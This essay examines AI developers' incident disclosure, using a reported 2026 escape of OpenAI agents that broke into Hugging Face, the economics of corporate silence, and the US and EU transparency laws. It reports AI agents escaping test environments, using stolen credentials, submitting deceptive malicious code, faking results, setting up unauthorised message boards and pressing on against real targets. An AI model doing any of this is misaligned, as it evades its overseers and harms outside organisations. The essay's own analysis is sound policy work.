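Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the research model, which the company had locked away. The three of them also had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

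OpenAI also had the right to remove any information that was not yet public, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators said that, apart from the omissions they had marked in the text, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

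The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they admitted that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be gentle that a court or regulator would not have.

### Would the public have learned of it without Hugging Face?

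OpenAI would probably have discovered its own role even if Hugging Face had published nothing. Its own security tool raised the alert of 19 July, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. Staff found the stolen credentials a day later. OpenAI would presumably still have asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and the two companies could then have compared their findings in private.

Whether either company would have told the public is conjecture. OpenAI published nothing about the agents' behaviour in May, June or early July, but that is weak evidence of what it would have done about a break-in at another company, since most of the trouble its staff knew of then was on its own network. Its prompt admission on 21 July is also weak evidence, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and by then knew who was responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. The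 update of 28 July is perhaps better evidence. In it, OpenAI volunteered that agents had got into accounts on other services, though by then much of the industry was demanding details.

Hugging Face might have gone public later, after contacting anyone whose data was affected. Leaving aside any legal duty to report, OpenAI might have described the escape in its next system card, among many other test results. I can't guess the details with much confidence, but the public would very likely have learned less, and later.

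### How OpenAI describes its openness

OpenAI presents its disclosures as a way to help others. In a post on 21 July, it said it was sharing early findings to help defenders understand the attack and to show what models could now do. The post ends with a remark by Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." In August, OpenAI gave a similar reason for its updates and its talk at Black Hat. It called the breach a "warning shot" and promised to keep sharing what it learned.

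A fair amount of evidence supports this account. The technical report runs to 38 pages, with a timeline often exact to the minute. It includes facts embarrassing to the company that outsiders could hardly have found, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI also dated its corrections. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that revising a public account is not a failure as long as the changes are visible, because readers can then see what the company knew at each point.

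OpenAI was less forthcoming about its own people. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". It did not explain why nothing came of the observation in May, and said that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It also described the breach as the result of a rare combination of events. The exact combination may have been rare, but the behaviour behind it evidently was not, as several researchers told METR's team that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

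### What other developers then disclosed

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

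Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. In one incident, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic argued that these were mainly operational failures, and that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had not deliberately escaped. The distinction is reasonable, although the model that got into the database carried on after recognising that its target was real.

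The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so neither could have disclosed them first. Anthropic did well to publish within a week of discovering the intrusions, but its monitoring was poor, because it had held the evidence for up to three months without knowing what was in it. The company also said that it was discussing an independent review with METR, but the review was still being planned at the end of August.

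The Decoder reported that METR had by then proposed that developers keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Government testers were another source. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

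Google and Meta have also disclosed that their most advanced AI escaped from test environments and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge, according to the New York Times article in DT Next. The reporters did not say when the companies disclosed this or what prompted them to. Of Google, Meta and Anthropic, only Anthropic is known to have searched for such incidents because of OpenAI's admission.

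## Why do developers keep this knowledge inside?

AI developers keep this knowledge inside partly because their market doesn't meet the ideal conditions that would lead companies to publish it. In a result called unraveling, economists have shown that under those conditions every company but the worst would publish what it knows about its own product, because customers would take silence as a bad sign.

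### Why silence should not pay

Grossman (1981) gives an early version of the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using the example of a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The buyer also concludes that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number, even without a competitor.

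The same logic applies to a whole industry. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company can prove its own score for free, and customers prefer safer products. At first, customers assume that a silent company is average and rate it at 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing its score. Only companies between 0 and 50 then stay silent, so customers lower their estimate to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 now publish, the estimate falls to 12.5, and so on, until only the worst company has no reason to publish.

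AI developers leave many of the transparency index's questions unanswered. *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice*, a survey by the economists David Dranove and Ginger Zhe Jin, lists eight assumptions behind unraveling, and several of them don't hold for AI. One is that sellers know the quality of their own products, which AI developers often don't.

Customers also need to be able to check what the seller tells them. Grossman set aside statements too vague to verify, such as a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's announcement that a model is its safest yet is also too vague to verify. Even a precise figure is hard to check without access to the model.

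In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result as Grossman, using a salesman and a buyer, and states a further assumption that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders usually can't verify such a statement from an AI company, because they don't know which tests it ran.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones and leaves out the rest. A buyer who knows the salesman does this will assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. But someone who reads one news story about a 200-page system card may not realise that the card also contains unflattering material.

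### What costs and trusting readers do

A small cost is enough to stop the unraveling partway. Suppose that publishing costs a company *c* points of the value it gets from its reputation. If every company below some threshold *t* stays silent, sceptical customers rate the silent ones at *t*/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

If disclosing loses a company 15 points, the lowest 30% of companies stay silent. Dranove and Jin see a similar pattern in American hospitals, which often advertise high rankings but keep quiet about average ones.

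Trusting readers have a similar effect. Suppose that publishing is free again, but that a share *s* of the audience always assumes a silent company is average. Silence is now worth 50 to this group and *t*/2 to everyone else:

*t* = 50*s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*/2, so *t* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*)

If half the audience is trusting, the lowest third of companies stay silent. If disclosure also has a cost, the threshold below which companies stay silent becomes (100*s* + 2*c*)/(1 + *s*). With a cost of 15 and a half-trusting audience, the threshold is about 53, so even some companies that are better than average stay silent. Sceptics would then be wrong to assume that every silent company is dangerous. These values of *c* and *s* are only illustrations, and a real company faces different costs for different facts.

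In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report laboratory evidence that *s* is above zero. They had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information, and a receiver then had to act on the information or on the silence. They also asked players what they believed, to find out whether senders expected to get away with silence and how receivers interpreted it.

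In the experiment, senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI, because someone who assumes that an unpublished safety test went well will probably never see the result. Receivers also knew that the sender had something to reveal, whereas many people don't know that a particular test exists. The share of people who are too trusting could therefore be larger among the public than in the laboratory.

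### Rivals

The value of *c* depends on how much a developer loses by publishing, and companies often argue that publishing would help their competitors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this argument in December 2025 when it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's claim that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. In the complaint, as quoted in SoylentNews' *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care about where AI training data comes from*, xAI argues that a competitor could see what data xAI had and lacked, and that if OpenAI spotted an important dataset on the list, it would almost certainly acquire it too.

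This worry is plausible, but xAI did not show that it applied to its own data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. The day after suing, xAI had also posted a short summary that it said gave away no secrets. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without going to court.

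xAI appealed. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The company also argues that the law violates its right to free speech, and the first judge saw a "distinct possibility" that this argument would succeed. On the other side, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation, supports disclosure because a few large companies control what everyone else can learn about their systems.

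Competition is a good reason to protect a method that still gives a company an edge, such as a new way of cleaning data, or its plans for the next training run. A general summary can leave these out, and most lose their value within months or a few years, so companies could often publish them later. OpenAI, for example, eventually published a record of pretraining loss that went back to GPT-3.5. Competition is a much weaker reason to withhold safety failures, because a rival gains little from knowing how often another company's model cheats. Keeping information from the public also doesn't stop staff from taking secrets with them when they leave. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees, but Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge found too little in the complaint to suggest that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used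 them.

Anthropic gives a less selfish reason for secrecy. In 2023 it said it rarely published research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up the field, and Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's 2026 report in much the same way. If rapid progress is dangerous, this secrecy protects everyone, but it also preserves Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular cut. So it helps when a group like METR, which has seen the original, tells readers whether the missing passages matter to the conclusion.

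### Attackers and misuse

Security is a better reason for secrecy than competition, but it applies to fewer facts. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations by hostile users or misaligned models. Describing how a company trained a model to be honest will seldom help anyone attack the model, but describing exactly what a filter looks for might. Companies can still publish something about their safeguards, as OpenAI did when it described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment.

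A company has good reason to keep the details of a security hole secret until it has fixed it, and for longer if the same attack works on other companies' systems. It can usually disclose sooner that the hole existed and how serious it was. Much of what OpenAI initially left out about the Hugging Face breach, such as the fact that staff had let a test continue on 27 June, would not have helped an attacker.

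Dangerous knowledge about a model's abilities is a harder case. A developer that finds its model can explain a new route to a biological weapon should not publish the explanation. But biosecurity experts and government officials need to hear about the discovery immediately, as Transformer argued. The risk of misuse is a reason to choose the recipients carefully and leave out the instructions, but the public can still learn that the model has crossed a threshold.

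### Lawsuits and embarrassment

If a company publishes an account of its own mistakes, a plaintiff may quote it in court, so saying little is safer, particularly about training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that non-disclosure can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material and also makes it harder for researchers to assess how the data affects a model's safety. The company's lawyers may be right to advise silence, but the people whose work the company used have good reason to want the information.

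A more respectable form of this concern is that if lawyers can use every doubt an engineer writes down, engineers may write down fewer, and the company will be slower to find its own mistakes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that greater transparency and better records of risk management can make frontier development both safer and cheaper. This may well be true over many years and many companies, but it is less persuasive to a manager facing a lawsuit. Delaying disclosure doesn't help much either, since an old admission can be as damaging as a new one.

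The law can also push companies towards openness. If courts reliably punished developers for withholding bad news, customers could treat silence as mildly reassuring, because a company with a serious problem would probably have reported it. This works only if people discover hidden failures fairly often, since otherwise a company can reasonably bet that nobody will find out.

Developers probably keep a lot of this knowledge secret because it is embarrassing, which does not justify secrecy at all. Partial release won't solve the problem, because a company will cut the embarrassing parts first. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential, which would make companies less defensive and more willing to cooperate. That may be a good way to fix a bad practice, but the public would still not know about it.

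### Staff time and scattered knowledge

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company has to list the models and decide who will report on them, though they did not measure how much work reporting would take. Later reports could reuse test results and the summaries that companies already have to write for regulators. To keep the burden low, they recommend starting with four of their questions, including what safeguards are in place and how internal models differ from public ones in ability.

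Lack of time is a reasonable excuse for a small company or a report that comes out a few weeks late, but not for a permanent gap at a company the size of Google, when smaller companies like AI21 Labs and Writer answered the transparency index's questions. Still, the expense of disclosure is a reason not to require companies to publish everything. Dranove and Jin describe a 1982 result by the economist Boyan Jovanovic that if companies stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, society loses more than it gains by forcing them all to disclose.

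Sometimes a company as a whole does not know what some of its staff know, as happened at OpenAI with the agents' message board. The company then needs time to piece the facts together, but it can publish what it has so far, mark it as provisional and correct it later, as OpenAI did from July onwards.

A company can't use scattered knowledge as an excuse once someone has told the people in charge, as two OpenAI employees did about weak monitoring. The excuse also becomes less convincing each time a company uses it, because managers decide how their teams share information.

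### Four ways of managing what others learn

All of these pressures can lead a company to do more than stay silent. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall) uses the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four kinds of harmful practice. The evidence that AI developers engage in them is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

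A company can influence what research takes place, including by not looking for problems it would rather not find. Economists explain that if a drug company must publish every study of side effects, it may run fewer studies. Charnock and colleagues are concerned that pressure to disclose could similarly discourage AI developers from examining their own governance too closely.

Several cases in AI look like deliberate ignorance from the outside. OpenAI ran hacking tests with poor monitoring despite its employees' warnings, and Anthropic had evidence of real intrusions in its records but did not examine it. For weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model's safety at all. But there is no evidence in any of these cases that the company feared what it would find. OpenAI's executives told the employees that speed was the reason, and Anthropic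 seems not to have suspected anything. Deliberate ignorance in AI is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but it has not been established. It would also be unusually hard to prove, because if nobody ran a study, there are no results to leak.

Developers' control over who sees information, inside and outside the company, is much better documented. OpenAI and Anthropic both removed material from METR's reports, and OpenAI once had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Some of the removed material could have helped a competitor or an attacker, so not every cut was necessarily harmful. But the evidence shows that developers have the power to decide what to disclose, and that they use it.

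A company can also influence how far people trust the evidence, as cigarette makers notoriously did. AI developers have a large say in their outside testers' work, and concern about future access affected some of METR's drafting. There is good evidence of influence, but little evidence in these cases of an organised effort to discredit inconvenient research. The closest example is perhaps xAI's claim in court that summaries of training data could not possibly help consumers. The judge replied that this "strains credulity", since someone might want to know, for example, whether a model had learned from medical data before trusting it on medicine.

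The last practice is to avoid acknowledging a risk. Here AI looks different from tobacco, because its leading companies publicize the general danger themselves. Transformer noted that in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both warning that their models were close to helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies can be sincere about such general risks and still be reluctant to discuss their own failures. OpenAI, for example, wavered over whether it should have responded faster to early signs of the breach in its research network in June.

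Ezell and Bucknall suggest seven groups of remedies, including moving risk assessment outside the company, limiting what it can call confidential, protecting people who report risks, and giving some internal records more legal protection so that staff can be candid. The most interesting remedy is to require certain experiments, because a duty to publish results doesn't cover tests the company never ran, and could give it a reason not to run them.

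### The penalty for candour

Honest companies can also look worse than secretive ones. Suppose again, as in the earlier model, that publishing is free and half the audience assumes a silent company is average. A company with a score of 40 publishes it, because its average rating would be only about 33 if it stayed silent (50 from the trusting half and 17 from the sceptical half). A company with a score of 10 stays silent. The trusting half then rates the silent company at 50 and the honest one at 40, although the honest one is far safer.

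Incident counts make the distortion worse, because a company that searches harder finds more. Anthropic searched its old test runs and reported three break-ins. A developer that never searched its records has none to report, which readers could mistake for a better result. Anthropic also admitted that about half of its computer-use training tasks encouraged or allowed cheating. That may be terrible, but without the same audit at other companies, nobody can tell whether it is unusually bad or normal.

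A company may also withhold a good result because publishing it would lead people to expect the figure next year, when it may be worse. Dranove and Jin list this among the reasons why even high-quality sellers stay silent. Another reason is that bad news can hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers kept quiet about long-term harm even when their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have put people off smoking altogether. An AI company that describes in detail how its model deceived people may similarly frighten customers away from every chatbot, including its own. Charnock and colleagues also warn that when a developer is open about its governance, a rival with stronger governance may use the comparison to argue that it does not need to improve.

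It is unclear how large this penalty is. Specialists often give a company credit for publishing bad news, and Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure builds trust and can lead competitors to improve. But a company may care more about a headline that reaches millions of its customers than about the approval of a few hundred experts.

The penalty shrinks if every company has to answer the same question at the same time, because readers can then compare companies' results with each other, rather than with companies that published nothing. Charnock and colleagues describe a first step. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies. To compare incidents fairly, readers would need to know how many incidents each company found, how many test runs it did and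 how thoroughly it searched. A common measure may also lead companies to focus on whatever it covers and neglect the rest.

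## What must developers publish, and what do only regulators see?

Four laws now require AI developers to disclose part of what they know: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. Under the three American laws, companies publish their safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, but report incidents and the risks of internal use confidentially to state officials. The EU's law requires developers to disclose more to the regulator than the American laws do, but less to the public.

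SB 53 is a compromise. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after eight members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then set out an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, and others check their claims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopted key elements of the report. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, gave up direct rules on how companies operate and relied on transparency instead. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

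New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted its own law in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same basic template, with a mandatory independent audit as the main addition.

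### The four laws side by side

The three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer of such a model has a few basic duties, and a "large" developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, has many more. The laws differ mainly in their details. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's rewritten RAISE Act (New York State Assembly, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) give them 72 hours. Fines in Illinois rise from $1 million to $3 million after the first violation, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

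The AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market. It has extra rules for models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

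| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Frontier developers, mostly large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | All providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for systemic-risk models |
| What is public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model that includes risk summaries | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, sometimes summaries of safety documents |
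| What only regulators see | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | The same | The same | Technical documentation, full safety documents and incident reports |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
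| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Yearly from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the regulator can test models itself |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

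State laws require every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, most of which a customer could find on the product page. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this is enough. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing such cards, so the main change for them is that the summaries must appear by the day of release. This deadline would rule out a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

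The safety framework binds a company more tightly. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but if it is a large developer, the state can fine it for not following them. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise little. The company may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York tries to prevent vagueness by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each of ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them.

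The state laws deal with catastrophic risk, so they don't close most of the gaps that the transparency index found. None of them requires a company to disclose its training data, computing power, energy use or number of users. The AI Act does require a public summary of training content. Providers must also document the computing power and energy used in training, but this documentation is for the regulator, which must keep trade secrets confidential.

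The American threshold may already be out of date. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If Kaplan counted the way the laws do, those models are not frontier models in California, and Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report on them. The EU's lower threshold probably covers many of them. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the state should update its definition.

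### Models that only the company uses

SB 53 requires a developer in California to publish a report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. Giving an outside tester temporary access does not count as deployment. A company could use a powerful model for its own research for a year without publishing anything about that model.

SB 53 also requires the public framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months. In California the company can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it. Only officials who need the summaries may read them, and nobody can obtain them through a public-records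 request.

The public learns how a company says it assesses its internal models, but the company's conclusions go only to the state. The state receives a summary of the company's own assessment, so if staff underestimate a problem, the summary will contain the same error.

The gap in the EU is different, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. A company that keeps a model to itself indefinitely could argue that the Act never applied to it. The Code expects companies to consider risks throughout a model's life, but only its signatories have committed to that.

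### Redactions and misleading statements

When an American developer redacts a passage in a required document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the full version for five years. A developer cannot legally redact a passage just because it is embarrassing, but SB 53 provides no routine check on whether redacted passages contained trade secrets. In Illinois, starting in 2028, auditors will be able to compare the redacted and full versions.

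All three states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith do not break the rule.

This ban could make silence more informative. The economic argument that silence looks bad assumes companies cannot lie, and a credible penalty for lying brings the market a little closer to that. But the ban covers only catastrophic risk, and it is hard to tell when leaving something out makes a statement misleading. For example, OpenAI's first post on the Hugging Face breach left out the events of May. To punish this under SB 53, the state would have to show that the omission was material and concerned catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that whoever wrote the post did not know about those events.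 California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the breach on other grounds, public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### Did the Hugging Face breach count as an incident?

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company without human supervision. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and three of them require serious harm.

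One part covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, if this "results in death or bodily injury". Another covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.

A further part covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct was of a kind the law covers, since SB 53 names both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control. But a risk is catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. No known harm from the breach came near that. The law does not count a fall in a company's share price toward the total.

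The remaining part does not require an injury. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring. The faked results that METR's investigators found in some transcripts might qualify, but two more conditions apply. One is that the deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exception is narrower than Mission Local's summary, which describes a rule about incidents outside evaluations. ExploitGym tested how well the agents could hack, and OpenAI did not design it to make them deceive their developer.

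The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a report would probably have failed on this requirement. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to pass a test, and that the investigators had found only small experiments in faking records. A critic could reply that the same agents were part of a group of hundreds attacking a real company. Snow was clearly right about the three parts that require harm, but the part on deception is debatable. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of faked results. The office's spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

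New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition, so the breach would probably not have counted there either, even if their laws had been in force. New York's regulator can, however, consider further reporting requirements.

The EU's rules come closer to covering the breach, but it is unclear whether they do. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Breaking into Hugging Face may not qualify. But the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and it counts cyberattacks as such breaches. OpenAI could argue that the Act's research exemption applied to the unreleased model behind most of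 the agents. That argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

If the breach at Hugging Face had met the American definition, the public would have gained little. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and announced its role the next day. A report would have been due on 23 July under a 72-hour rule, or on 4 August in California. A report about an earlier event would have been more useful. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. If that had counted, a 72-hour rule would have required a report to officials by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the agents had lost their access.

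These incident reports are also short and confidential. In California, a report gives the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Officials may share it with other parts of government, but the public gets only an anonymised annual summary.

### What has come out so far

The state laws have so far made little new information public. New York's and Illinois's are not yet in force. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before then, as SB 53 states, so a framework on a company's website is not evidence that the law worked. At the hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

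The Office of Emergency Services has to produce its first summary of incidents in January 2027. Until then, outsiders have no legal right to know how many reports it has received. Mission Local found that the law also didn't cover several other incidents, including break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models. In another, reported by Reuters, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May.

The EU's regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, has been more active since it gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal questions later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29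 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Mondaq describes two groups of requests from the Commission. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks. Some of these companies may not have been breaking the law, because providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission has not named the developers that received the safety questions, so the public knows about the inquiry but not which companies it involves.

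In the EU, too, regulators appear to have known about incidents before the public did. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about their July incidents before announcing them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which cites Reuters. Yet Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that Europe had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. An association of small digital businesses told Soares that Europe had responded with "silence". These accounts can all be true if the Commission did not share what the companies had told it, even with legislators such as Benifei.

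Wiener's office has used this contrast to promote SB 53, pointing out in a California State Senate press release that companies disclose their safety plans privately in the EU and publicly in California. That is an advantage for safety plans, but California also keeps information about incidents and internal use private.

### Who checks what the companies report?

Critics of SB 53 argue that it relies on what companies say and does little to verify it. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI allowed them to. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that their report was good but contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures, which were outside the agreed scope. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach.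 In 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that California's leaders had weakened key provisions of SB 53, which critics said left loopholes.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the basic design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating evidence for later laws, and it relies on companies for that evidence because they know most about the technology.

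They do not consider the present law sufficient. They recommend that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also point to early decisions that will shape how the law works for years, such as which companies it covers, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials sort incident reports. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in these decisions. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

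The defence is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether the law produces evidence. The most important AI incident of 2026 did not, in the state's view, require a report. Lawmakers learned about it from the victim, invited investigators, the press and OpenAI, and could have done so without SB 53.

Illinois has gone further with a law that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor who has expertise in frontier models and no financial interest in the company. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

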